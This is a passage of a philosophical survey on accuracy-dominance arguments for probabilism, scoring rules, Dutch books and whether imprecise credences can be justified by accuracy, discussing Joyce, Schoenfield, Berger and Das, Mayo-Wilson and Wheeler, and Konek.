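The theorem also compares only agents with credences in the same propositions. Someone with credence 0.5 in Heads and no opinion about Tails has a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.50 of an agent with 0.5 in both, since lower scores are better. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them doesn't help, because an agent who is certain of one tautology and has no other opinions gets the best average. Carr began the study of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to ranking populations of different sizes in population ethics. Without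 a solution, accuracy dominance can't show that an agent ought to have a credence in a proposition on which it has none.

### The choice of scoring rule

The theorem requires strict propriety, and critics have asked why a measure of inaccuracy should have that property. Suppose someone will draw a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, scores two sets of credences by adding up the absolute differences between credence and truth value, so a lower total means greater accuracy. Credences of 1/3 in each colour total 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. Credences of 0 in each colour total 1. By this measure, it is more accurate to be certain that the ball will have none of the three colours than to give each colour its actual chance.

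Norton generalises the point by raising the difference to a power *n*, which is 2 for the Brier score. With three or more possible outcomes, no other value of *n* favours coherent credences. If we cube the differences for the three balls, the best equal credences are about 0.414 each, which add up to 1.24. With 28 outcomes and *n* = 4, the best equal credences are 1/4 each, which add up to 7. The theorem fails even when *n* is 1.99 or 2.01. Norton concludes that the result depends almost entirely on the choice of rule and very little on the idea of accuracy itself.

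Exponents close to 2 are only a minor problem for the argument. With an exponent of 2.01, the best equal credences for the three balls add up to about 1.005, so someone unsure of the exact exponent would still have reason to be very nearly coherent. The cube and the plain difference are more serious problems, because a defender of the argument needs an independent reason to reject them.

In 1998 Joyce proposed a list of axioms for measuring inaccuracy. Under one of them, if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set midway between them must be less inaccurate than either, because "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports Patrick Maher's reply that this reason supports only a weaker axiom, that the midpoint can't be more inaccurate. Joyce's theorem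 fails with the weaker axiom.

Joyce gave a better defence in 2009:

1. Any probability function could turn out to give the objective chances.
2. Someone who knows the chances, and nothing else relevant, should adopt exactly those chances as her credences.
3. If she expected other credences to be at least as accurate, she could rationally switch to them without any new evidence, which contradicts 2.

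An acceptable measure must therefore be strictly proper. The plain difference fails this test, because it would lead someone who knew that each ball had a 1/3 chance to drop her credences to 0.

Hájek doubts the first premise because a proposition about the chances may not itself have a chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the doubt to propositions of ethics and mathematics. Norton objects that the defence is circular, because it protects only probability functions from being dominated, and once a measure must protect all of them, every incoherent set of credences is dominated. But Joyce's premise is that every coherent set of credences is sometimes the right one, while his conclusion is that an incoherent set never is. Someone can accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion, and most opponents of probabilism probably would.

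Pruss gives a stronger version of Norton's objection in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*. Imagine an opponent who thinks that credences of 0.6 in Heads and 0.6 in Tails can be rational. She can avoid Dutch books by valuing packages of bets as a whole. A ticket on either side is worth 60 cents to her, but the pair is worth only the $1 it is sure to pay. Pruss gives a general formula for such values. If Joyce convinces her that nobody with rational credences should expect other credences to be more accurate, she will apply this to her own credences and reject the Brier score, because it makes 0.5 and 0.5 sure to score better. Pruss proves that no accuracy measure can meet this requirement for her credences and also yield the dominance theorem. He concludes that accuracy arguments give probabilism some support, but not much. His opponent has to adopt an unusual theory of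 value to hold her position, so the argument may be more persuasive to someone who begins undecided.

### Rivals that change with the rule

Even among strictly proper rules, the credences that dominate under one rule may not dominate under another. Aaron Bronfman first raised this objection. For the agent with credence 0.6 in Heads and 0.6 in Tails, the coherent rivals that dominate under the ordinary Brier score have a credence in Heads between about 0.49 and 0.51. If we care more about Tails and give its penalty nine times the weight, the rule is still strictly proper, but the dominating rivals now have a credence in Heads between about 0.417 and 0.424. No coherent rival dominates under both rules. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would leave the agent worse off than its current credences by the second rule if the coin lands tails, and moving to 0.42 and 0.58 would leave it worse off by the first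 rule if the coin lands heads. An agent that considers both rules legitimate might reasonably keep its current credences.

One reply is that a single rule is objectively correct, usually the Brier score. Another is that each agent has its own rule, which reflects what it cares about. On either view, the agent has a specific alternative to adopt. Levinstein doubts that the objection succeeds even if neither reply works. The agent knows that it could improve by each candidate rule, even if it can't make all the improvements at once.

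### Dominance and evidence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argue that moving to a dominating rival can mean ignoring evidence. Suppose you know that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. You rightly have credence 0.7 in Heads, but you have credence 0.6 in Tails. Under the Brier score, every coherent rival that dominates your credences puts Heads between about 0.53 and 0.57. To guarantee greater accuracy, you would have to give up the one credence that matches your evidence.

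The example depends on treating the evidence as if it concerned only heads. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the chance of tails is 0.3, and the natural correction is to adopt credences of 0.7 and 0.3. These don't dominate yours, because their penalty is higher if the coin lands tails (0.98 against 0.65), though it is lower if the coin lands heads (0.18 against 0.45). Given the known chances, their expected penalty is 0.42 and yours is 0.51.

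The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a norm that uses this comparison to rule out credences if some alternative has a better expected score under every chance function that might be correct, provided that the alternative has no such rival itself. This stronger norm explains why 0.7 and 0.3 are better than 0.7 and 0.6, but it relies on the principle that credences should defer to chances, which simple dominance does not require. Simple dominance shows that your credences are flawed, but not which coherent credences you should have instead. It does not even rule out a forecaster giving rain 0.9 every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

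### The equivalence with Dutch books

One half of de Finetti's equivalence, that a rival with a lower penalty in every world exposes the agent to a Dutch book, takes one line of algebra. Let *p* stand for the agent's credences, *q* for a rival's and *v* for the truth values. Then:

Σ(*v* − *p*)² − Σ(*v* − *q*)² = 2Σ(*q* − *p*)(*v* − *p*) − Σ(*q* − *p*)²

If the rival always scores better, the left side is positive in every world, and so is Σ(*q* − *p*)(*v* − *p*). That sum is the profit of a bookmaker who buys *q* − *p* tickets on each proposition at the agent's prices, or sells them where *q* − *p* is negative. The dominating rival's credences therefore determine a set of bets that makes the bookmaker a profit in every world. When the agent has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 and the rival has 0.5 and 0.5, the bookmaker sells a tenth of a ticket on each side of the coin, collecting 12 cents and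 paying out 10.

*Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, extended the equivalence from the Brier score to other strictly proper rules, under mild conditions. If the rule is continuous, every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent one. If the rule has jumps, there may be no such coherent forecast, and the dominating alternative may have to be a random choice among forecasts.

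The standard dominance theorems cover only finitely many propositions, whereas de Finetti's Dutch-book argument applies to any set of propositions, finite or infinite. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, considers this a serious gap, because scientists routinely use probability functions over infinitely many propositions and it must sometimes be rational to adopt them. He proves a dominance theorem with no limit on the number of propositions, but it requires an extra condition on the measure of inaccuracy, and natural measures that satisfy all the conditions are hard to find. One of his example measures scores only the propositions about two chosen worlds.

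In other infinite cases, betting is the stricter test. Imagine a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, and an agent with credence 0 that any given ticket will win. De Finetti's version of the axioms allows this, because it requires probabilities to add up only over finite collections. If the agent sells every ticket for $0, the price that matches its credence, it is sure to pay out $1. Its total Brier score is 1 whichever ticket wins, and no rival is sure to do better. A rival with a finite penalty must have credences that shrink toward 0 for later tickets. If a late enough ticket wins, the rival's credence in that ticket barely lowers its penalty, while its credences in the losing tickets raise it by more. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) gives general conditions under which infinitely many forecasts can avoid dominance when they are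 scored together but not when they are used as betting prices.

### Mirror images and adversaries

Hájek objected that each argument, as first stated, has a parallel argument against coherence. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could sell both tickets instead of buying them. It would take in $1.20, pay out $1 and gain 20 cents whatever happens. Coherent agents never make a sure gain from bets at their own prices, so one could argue that coherence is irrational because it forgoes that gain. Hájek's remedy is to consider all the bets that an agent finds fair or better than fair. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in each side will buy both tickets at 40 cents each and make 20 cents for certain. Coherent and incoherent agents can then both make sure gains, but only incoherent ones can suffer sure losses.

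The corresponding problem for accuracy is that if coherent credences also had dominating rivals, having one would not count against incoherence. Pruss notes Hájek's point that the argument must rule this out. It does so by assuming that the scoring rule is proper, which is the premise Norton disputes.

The accuracy and Dutch-book arguments share a mathematical core but start from different premises. The Dutch-book argument relies on premises about prices, packages of bets and bookmakers, while the accuracy argument assumes that credences aim at truth and that a strictly proper scoring rule measures how far they fall short. An agent who never meets a bookmaker, or who refuses all bets, can therefore still be criticized for needless inaccuracy.

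The accuracy argument can nevertheless fail when an adversary makes the facts depend on your beliefs. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who can read your mind controls whether X is true. If your credences are 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, he makes X true, and your Brier score is 0.05. With any other credences, he makes X false if you think it more likely than not, and true otherwise. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 are more accurate than 0.8 and 0.1 whether X is true or false, but if you adopt them, he will make X false and you will score 1.445. Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that dominance reasoning doesn't apply when beliefs influence the facts in this way.

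### Accuracy as success in many decisions

Mark Schervish found a closer link between accuracy and betting in 1989. Suppose Alice will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price *q* that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. Her credence in rain is *x*, so she buys if *q* is less than *x*. If it rains, she has missed a profit of 1 − *q* at every price above *x*. If it stays dry, she has lost *q* at every price below *x*. Averaged over all the prices, her loss compared with the best choice in hindsight is:

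- (1 − *x*)²/2 if it rains
- *x*²/2 if it stays dry

These amounts are half of her Brier score. The same method covers any choice between two options where one is better if it rains and the other if it doesn't. In Levinstein's example, taking an umbrella leaves Alice 2 units of value worse off on a dry day and 3 better off on a wet one, so she should take it if her credence in rain is above 0.4. Every such choice has a cut-off, and by Schervish's theorem, a weighted average of the losses over possible cut-offs is always a proper scoring rule. The rule is strictly proper if every range of cut-offs has some weight.

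Weighting all cut-offs equally gives the Brier score, while giving more weight to those near 0 and 1 gives the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. Levinstein points out that the difference between credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 that your house will burn down matters a great deal when you buy insurance, so a rule that gives weight to low cut-offs suits that proposition. For rain, hardly any decision depends on whether your credence is above 0.95.

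Levinstein argues that an agent's scoring rule should reflect the decisions it expects to face. On this account, strict propriety is a reasonable requirement because it suits an agent that can't rule out any cut-off. The account also answers Bronfman's question about which rule to use. But it can't support probabilism independently of the Dutch-book argument, because Levinstein relies on Dutch books to justify his starting assumption that a rational agent has coherent credences.

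He also assumes that a single probability function represents the agent, and leaves open what happens without that assumption. The averaging depends on it. If Alice's credence in rain were a range from 0.3 to 0.5, that range would not determine whether she takes an umbrella when the cut-off is 0.4, so her average loss would have no definite value until she adopted a further rule for choosing.

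## Why no ordinary scoring rule favours imprecise credences

To tell whether sharp credences dominate imprecise ones, we need a way to score a range. Suppose a forecaster announces a lower and an upper probability of rain, *p* and *q*. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, considered applying the Brier score to whichever end of the range is closer to the truth. The penalty is then (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *p*² if it stays dry, so someone who announces "0 to 1" every day always gets a perfect score. They also considered adding a penalty for imprecision, such as the width of the range, *q* − *p*, but then a forecast of 0.5 beats a forecast of 0.25 to 0.75 whether or not it rains.

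A smaller charge doesn't solve the problem. Here are the penalties for three forecasts when the charge is zero, a quarter of the width, and the full width:

| Forecast | No charge | Quarter of the width | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Each forecast gets the same penalty whether or not it rains, so under each rule one of the three is sure to beat the other two, whatever the forecaster's beliefs or evidence. For example, if the rule adds a quarter of the interval's width to the penalty, a forecaster who knows nothing and one who knows that the chance is 0.5 both do best to announce 0.25 to 0.75.

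### The impossibility theorem

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous scoring rule with real-number penalties is strictly proper for lower and upper forecasts. They published the full version of the result in 2012.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a precise forecaster expects her own credence to score better than any other. An imprecise forecaster has many probability functions, which may disagree about which report has the best expected score, so she also needs a decision rule. Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* makes the related point that only some accuracy measures, paired with only some decision rules, recommend imprecision. But the theorem assumes very little about the decision rule. The rule must allow the forecaster to choose one report over another if the first never receives a higher penalty than the second.

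The proof below simplifies one by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*.

1. Suppose two different ranges, A and B, receive the same penalty if it rains. If it stays dry, one of them, say A, receives a penalty no higher than B's. A is then never worse than B, so a forecaster whose real belief is B may report A instead. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every range a different penalty for rain.
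2. Now change the forecast gradually from 0.2–0.6 to 0.4–0.6, then to 0.4–0.8, then to 0.2–0.8, and finally back to 0.2–0.6. This is a closed loop, and the penalty for rain changes continuously along it. Unless the penalty is constant, it has a highest and a lowest point on the loop. There are two routes from one to the other, and the penalty passes through every value in between on both. So two different ranges receive the same penalty for rain, which contradicts the first step.

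Precise credences avoid the problem because they lie on a line from 0 to 1, which contains no loops. The penalty if it rains can fall steadily as the credence in rain rises from 0 to 1, without repeating a value.

The theorem applies to rules whose penalty depends only on the report and the outcome. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) reaches the same negative result for such rules when the forecaster knows nothing about how anyone will use her forecast. The paper avoids this result only by adding randomness to the scoring.

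### Schoenfield's proof of a tie

A forecaster might lack an incentive to report her range even if the range were the most accurate belief she could have. Schoenfield therefore compares the accuracy of the belief states themselves, without assuming propriety of any kind. In her framework accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better, the reverse of a penalty. The agent has opinions only about Heads and Tails, and every function in her credal set obeys the probability axioms. Schoenfield puts three conditions on a measure of accuracy:

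- **Extension.** For precise credences, it agrees with some plausible ordinary measure. That measure is continuous, gives 1 to complete confidence in the truth and gives 0 to complete confidence in the falsehood.
- **Boundedness.** Every belief state, precise or imprecise, gets a number from 0 to 1.
- **Probabilistic Admissibility.** No alternative is at least as accurate as a coherent belief state in both outcomes and more accurate in one. This protects imprecise states as well as precise ones.

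On an ordinary measure based on the Brier score, an agent with credence *p* in Heads and 1 − *p* in Tails has accuracy 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the coin lands heads and 1 − *p*² if it lands tails. Now suppose that an arbitrary imprecise state has accuracy 0.64 if the coin lands heads.

If the coin lands heads, the accuracy of a precise credence *p* in heads rises continuously from 0 to 1 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so it equals 0.64 for some value of *p*. Solving 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 0.64 gives *p* = 0.4. If the coin lands tails, a credence of 0.4 has accuracy 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

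The imprecise state must also score 0.84 at Tails. If it scored 0.85, it would match the credence of 0.4 at Heads and be more accurate at Tails, which Probabilistic Admissibility forbids. If it scored 0.83, the credence of 0.4 would have the same advantage over it, which the condition also forbids. The same reasoning works for any other score at Heads, so every imprecise state about the coin is exactly as accurate as some precise credence, however the coin lands.

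To draw a conclusion about rationality, Schoenfield adds a principle she calls Permission: rationality can't require a belief state if, on every acceptable measure, some alternative is at least as accurate in every possible world. The principle is meant for people who think that all requirements on belief come from the pursuit of accuracy, a view often called accuracy-first epistemology. The pursuit of accuracy gives them no reason to choose the imprecise state over a credence of 0.4. Joyce holds the accuracy-first view and also thinks that the mystery coin requires an imprecise credence, so he has to give something up.

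### Accuracy without numbers

A defender of imprecise credences could reject Boundedness. If a belief has no exact value, perhaps its accuracy has none either, and a set of numbers would measure that accuracy better. Schoenfield's second proof allows accuracy to be any kind of object. It keeps Probabilistic Admissibility and adds **Strong Extensionality**, the requirement that the accuracy of a belief state depend only on how confident the agent is in each proposition and whether each one is true.

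An agent considering the mystery coin has the imprecise credence 0.05 to 0.95 in Heads and the same in Tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she has that range for one truth and one falsehood, so by Strong Extensionality her accuracy is the same in both outcomes. The same is true of an agent with credence 0.5 in each side. If the imprecise agent were more accurate than the precise one in one outcome, she would be more accurate in both, and her state would dominate a credence of 0.5, which Probabilistic Admissibility rules out. So the imprecise state is never more accurate than 0.5.

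This proof covers only ranges centred on 0.5, but those include the range that defenders of imprecise credences recommend for the mystery coin. It also doesn't show whether the two states are equally accurate or incomparable. If accuracy is a number, they must be equally accurate, and by the measure above both score 0.75. The rival is 0.5 on every measure, so Bronfman's objection, that different measures favour different rivals, doesn't apply.

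### Known chances

The second proof also shows that 0.5 can't be more accurate than the imprecise state in either outcome. If it were more accurate in one, it would be more accurate in both, which Probabilistic Admissibility also forbids. Schoenfield uses this to argue that an accuracy-first epistemologist shouldn't even permit imprecise credences.

Suppose you know that a coin is fair. David Lewis's Principal Principle, that credences should match known chances, requires a credence of 0.5 in Heads. But a range of 0.05 to 0.95 is never less accurate than 0.5, so by Permission, accuracy can't require 0.5. An accuracy-first epistemologist who wants to keep the Principal Principle must therefore reject one of the proof's conditions. The obvious one is Probabilistic Admissibility's protection of imprecise states. Anyone who thinks that each of those states is sometimes permissible needs this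 protection, so Schoenfield concludes that an accuracy-first epistemologist who keeps the Principal Principle should stop permitting imprecise states.

Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, suggest a way to block the argument. If you know that the chance of Heads is 0.5 but your credal set contains a function that gives Heads 0.9, that function violates the Principal Principle. Accuracy arguments for the principle, if they succeed, rule out the function. One could then hold that a rational credal set contains no function that would be ruled out on its own. But this means judging a set by its members as well as by its own accuracy, which goes beyond Permission.

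Schoenfield doesn't conclude that everyone must have precise credences. She finds it implausible that anyone's evidence about an election supports a credence like 0.63451, and suggests that the attitude a person has or ought to have may sometimes be indeterminate. She doubts whether a set of probability functions describes a real psychological alternative. Even if she is right that imprecise credences are never permissible, step 1 doesn't follow.

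### Ties and dominance

When an imprecise state and a credence of 0.4 are equally accurate in every world, neither dominates the other. Accuracy therefore can't require the agent to adopt the imprecise state or to replace it with 0.4. No third state dominates the imprecise one either, since any state that did would also dominate 0.4, which is undominated.

By contrast, the agent with credence 0.6 in each side of a coin is sure to become more accurate by moving to 0.5 in each. Step 1 needs a similar result showing that agents with imprecise credences are sure to become more accurate by adopting precise ones. A tie in accuracy undermines one argument that imprecise credences are required, but it gives an agent who has them no accuracy reason to become precise.

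In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield object that standard accuracy-based approaches allow an agent to switch rationally back and forth between precise and imprecise credences without new evidence. They develop an alternative on which an agent can rationally move arbitrarily from imprecise credences to precise ones, but never the other way. This favours precision more than a tie does, but it only permits agents to sharpen their beliefs and doesn't require them to.

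### Why a defender of precision may reject the tie

Probabilistic Admissibility is a natural premise for people who think that, for every imprecise state, some body of evidence calls for it. They can hardly accept that rationality sometimes requires a state that another one dominates. But someone who thinks that imprecise credences are always irrational has no reason to rule out that they are dominated, and would welcome that result. Schoenfield credits this point to Carr.

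Suppose the condition protects only precise credences. The imprecise state that scores 0.64 at Heads still can't score more than 0.84 at Tails, because it would then dominate a credence of 0.4. If it scores less, say 0.80, the credence of 0.4 is equally accurate at Heads and more accurate at Tails. So under this weaker condition, every imprecise state about the coin either ties with a precise credence or is weakly dominated by one.

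Numerical accuracy measures give precise credences an advantage. Defenders of precise and imprecise credences agree that precise credences are sometimes right, as with a fair coin, so both have reason to want a measure on which no precise credence is dominated. On any numerical measure that meets this condition, an agent can find a precise credence that is at least as accurate as her imprecise state.

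It still doesn't show that any imprecise state is dominated. A measure that gives the state 0.84 at Tails and one that gives it 0.80 both satisfy the weaker premise. To show dominance, a defender of precision has to choose a measure that penalises imprecise states, such as the Brier score with a penalty for the full width of the range. She then needs a reason for the penalty that doesn't assume that imprecise beliefs are defective.

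### More than two possibilities

Schoenfield's proofs rely on there being only two outcomes. If an agent also has opinions about whether the coin is fair, there are four possibilities: fair and heads, fair and tails, biased and heads, biased and tails. A precise and an imprecise state could be equally accurate if the coin is fair and lands heads, while each is more accurate than the other in some of the remaining three possibilities. Neither state would then dominate the other, and they wouldn't be equally accurate in all four.

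Berger and Das extend the result by scoring the agent's belief in each proposition separately. They require that:

- when a range contains only one number, its score agrees with an ordinary measure on which credences closer to the truth are more accurate;
- every score is a number from 0 to 1, and only certainty in the truth gets 1;
- no range, and no single number, is beaten both when the proposition is true and when it is false;
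- the accuracy of the whole belief state depends only on the scores for the separate propositions.

An argument much like Schoenfield's then shows that each range has the same score as some single number, whether the proposition is true or false. Replacing every range with its matching number gives a list of precise credences that is exactly as accurate as the imprecise state in every world. So accuracy never requires an imprecise state, however many possibilities there are.

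But the matching numbers may be incoherent. Suppose you know nothing about the bias of a four-sided die, and your credence that it will land on any given side is the whole range from 0 to 1. Let *c* be the number that matches this range. Your state is as accurate as a credence of *c* in each side, which is coherent only if *c* = 1/4. If you are equally ignorant about a five-sided die, the matching credences are coherent only if *c* = 1/5. Since *c* can't be both, the matching credences are incoherent for at least one of the dice. Some other credences therefore dominate them, and also dominate the imprecise state they match.

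The Brier score gives the following penalties, whichever side the die lands on:

| If the range 0 to 1 matches | Die | Penalty for total ignorance | Penalty for equal, coherent credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Four-sided | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | Five-sided | 0.8125 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | Four-sided | 0.76 | 0.75 |

In these examples the equal credences are strictly better in every outcome. Berger and Das prove only weak dominance, because they assume only that incoherent credences are weakly dominated. If the measure for precise credences is continuous and strictly proper, the dominance is strict by the standard theorem.

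Being dominated by precise credences, unlike being tied with them, would give some agents an accuracy reason to become precise. Not every imprecise state is dominated. Suppose that a range has the same score as its midpoint. In the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, the agent's ranges for blue and yellow each run from 0 to 2/3, so the matching credences are 1/3 for each colour. These add up to 1, so her state is only tied with them. Berger and Das think that most imprecise states will be dominated, because nothing in the construction makes the matching credences add up to 1.

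The last of their four conditions is the easiest to doubt. As with the urn, the separate ranges leave out a constraint that your credal set contains, here that the probabilities of the four sides add up to 1. A score based only on the ranges ignores that constraint, which is how a set of coherent functions comes to match an incoherent list. With precise credences the problem doesn't arise, since the list of numbers is the whole belief state. Berger and Das discuss a related difficulty. Take all the probability functions that give Heads between 0.2 and 0.8, and add an incoherent function that gives 0.8 to both Heads and Tails. The ranges stay the same, so under this condition the accuracy must too. Berger and Das keep the condition because it is appealing to think that the accuracy of a belief state depends only on the accuracy of its parts, and they would exclude the incoherent function on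 other grounds. A defender of imprecise credences can reasonably answer that some parts of her belief are constraints connecting several propositions.

Rejecting the condition doesn't restore the case for requiring imprecision. Suppose an agent has the same range of credences for each of *n* possibilities, as with the dice. Berger and Das prove, without using numerical scores, that she is exactly as accurate as someone with credence 1/*n* in each. The proof assumes Strong Extensionality, Probabilistic Admissibility and that any two belief states are comparable in accuracy. But this is another tie, and they grant that imprecise credences may still be permissible.

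### Weakening strict immodesty

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler look for a way to keep both accuracy and imprecision. They prove that six conditions are jointly inconsistent, where "rational" means rational as far as accuracy is concerned:

- **Imprecision.** A belief about a proposition can be a set of numbers from 0 to 1.
- **Extensionality.** Inaccuracy depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true.
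- **Quantifiability.** Inaccuracy is a non-negative real number.
- **Continuity.** Very similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate.
- **Admissibility.** If an agent considers one belief state rational, she also considers rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- **Strict immodesty.** A rational agent considers only her own belief state rational.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that if we give up continuity but keep the other conditions, the measure has to be discontinuous somewhere in every region of possible ranges, however small. They see no principled reason for that. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

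Joyce would give up quantifiability for imprecise beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that the same reasoning should apply to precise ones. Someone who is confident that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany is accurate about the first and inaccurate about the second. Combining the two into one number requires judging how much each matters. If Joyce refuses to make such judgments, they argue, he loses the accuracy argument for probabilism. This seems too strong, because incoherent credences are dominated under every choice of positive weights, even if the credences that dominate them differ with the weights. Joyce could therefore keep much of that argument without settling on a single measure.

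Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose replacing strict immodesty with mild immodesty, on which a rational agent considers her own belief state rational but may consider others rational too. Joyce had defended immodesty by comparing an agent who expects other credences to be more accurate with someone who says "X, but I don't believe X". Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept the comparison but point out that it only rules out thinking another state is better than one's own, since an agent who thinks another state is equally good isn't undermining herself. Strictly proper rules are useful to an experimenter who wants honest reports, but that is a practical reason to use them, not a requirement on belief.

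Consistent measures exist under a weaker condition. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler adopt it and add some modest requirements, such as that extending a range towards the truth never makes it less accurate and extending it away from the truth never makes it more accurate. They then prove that every acceptable measure gives an imprecise belief the same score as one precise credence within its range. One such measure scores each range by its midpoint.

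The midpoint rule seems unlikely to capture everything valuable about a belief. Under this rule, someone who has watched a coin land heads on half of many tosses and has a credence of 0.5 is as accurate as someone who knows nothing about the coin and has the range 0 to 1. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think imprecision reflects the quality of the evidence. They compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with someone who believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but the historian has better evidence. Evidence can therefore favour an imprecise state over a precise one even when the two are equally accurate.

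Berger and Das object that imprecise and sharp credences don't always tie on accuracy. Under the midpoint rule, total ignorance about the four-sided die has a penalty of 1.00, while a credence of 0.25 in each side has a penalty of 0.75 whichever side comes up. Evidence would then have to justify a guaranteed loss of accuracy, which is much harder than breaking a tie. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove their result for a single proposition, where no such loss can occur. To extend their proposal to the die, they would have to accept the loss or reject the assumption that overall accuracy depends only on the range of credences for each side taken separately.

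## Accuracy measures built for imprecise credences

Most of the results about ties assume that a good measure of accuracy never lets one coherent belief state dominate another. The philosopher Jason Konek rejects that assumption. He follows William James, who held that anyone seeking knowledge wants both to avoid error and to get at the truth, and that people can reasonably differ over which matters more. Having a wide range of credences helps an agent avoid error but does little to pin down the truth, while having an exact credence does the reverse. Konek therefore thinks a measure of accuracy should favour some coherent states over others, depending on how much weight it gives each goal.

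### Scoring the best and worst members of a set

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, builds a measure from an ordinary strictly proper rule such as the Brier score. In any given outcome, the functions in an agent's credal set receive different penalties. Konek takes a weighted average of the lowest and the highest:

α × lowest penalty + (1 − α) × highest penalty

The lowest penalty is small if the set contains at least one accurate function, so it measures how well the agent has avoided error. The highest penalty is small only if the set contains no very inaccurate functions, so it measures how well the agent has pinned down the truth. The number α, from 0 to 1, is the weight on avoiding error.

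Here are the penalties for three beliefs about a coin, which are the same whether it lands heads or tails:

| Credence in heads | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

When α is 0.5, the exact credence dominates both ranges. When α is 0.7, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 dominates the exact credence. In general, if α is 0.5 or less, only precise credences are undominated, and if α is higher, every precise credence except 0 and 1 is dominated. Each value of α leaves more than one credence undominated. For example, when α is 0.7, the ranges from 0.1 to 0.377 and from 0.6 to 0.891 are also undominated.

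For an agent with no evidence, Konek suggests comparing these states by a weighted average of their penalties in the worst and best outcomes, with at least half the weight on the worst. If α is 0.7, this method selects the range from 0.3 to 0.7. He concludes that an agent who starts with precise credences gambles too much on being right. This conclusion follows for people who care more about avoiding error than about being right, but the argument gives people who weight the two goals equally no reason to accept it.

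### False judgments and omissions

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes a belief state by the gambles that an agent judges acceptable. An agent with a credal set accepts a gamble only if its expected value is at least zero under every function in the set. Someone who knew the outcome would accept every gamble that pays and none that loses. Other agents may make a false judgment by accepting a gamble that loses, or an omission by failing to accept one that pays. In a simple version of Konek's inaccuracy measure, the penalty for a false judgment is λ times the loss, and the penalty for an omission is γ times the missed gain. A belief state's inaccuracy is the sum of these penalties over all possible gambles, weighted to keep the total finite.

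Suppose the gambles are on a coin toss and λ is twice γ. Take a gamble that wins *w* dollars on one side of the coin and loses *l* dollars on the other. Accepting it risks a penalty of 2γ*l*, and declining it risks a penalty of γ*w*. An agent who gives the two outcomes equal weight does best to accept only if *w* is at least twice *l*. An agent whose credal set runs from 1/3 to 2/3 follows the same rule. If the probability of heads is 1/3, a gamble that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails has an expected value of zero, and one with a smaller prize has a negative expected value.

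By this measure, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in heads accepts too many gambles. She will take a gamble that wins $1.50 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and also one that wins $1.50 on tails and loses $1 on heads. However the coin lands, she loses $1 on one of them, for a penalty of 2γ. If she declined both, she would miss one gain of $1.50, for a penalty of 1.5γ.

Now suppose the agent gives heads *k* times as much weight as tails. The undominated range, stated as odds on heads, runs from *k*γ/λ to *k*λ/γ. If λ is still twice γ and *k* is 2, the range in probabilities is 0.5 to 0.8. If λ equals γ, the two ends meet, so only precise credences are undominated. The same ranges are undominated under Konek's earlier measure when α/(1 − α) equals λ/γ.

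Konek assumes that λ is at least as large as γ. In their lecture slides *IP Scoring Rules*, Konek and Levinstein (2022) defend this assumption on the grounds that staying silent about a good gamble is no worse than accepting a bad one. The opposite assumption would also lead to a Dutch book. If omissions counted twice as much as false judgments, the best policy would be to risk $2 to win $1 on either side of the coin, and anyone who took both gambles would lose $1 for certain.

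Konek shows that when there are three possible outcomes and λ is greater than γ, every undominated state is coherent in Walley's sense, so it corresponds to a credal set. For any incoherent state, some small adjustment reduces the penalty whichever outcome occurs. This result is a counterpart of the accuracy argument for probabilism, but it doesn't assume exact credences.

But each pair of weights leaves only a limited family of states undominated. Konek hopes to find, for any credal set, a measure under which that set is undominated and every incoherent state is dominated. For three outcomes, he gives a procedure, which he calls "lamentably baroque", for constructing penalties to suit a chosen set. He proves that the set is undominated under these penalties, but his claim that every incoherent state is dominated depends on two conjectures that he leaves unproved.

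### Fitting the measure to the belief

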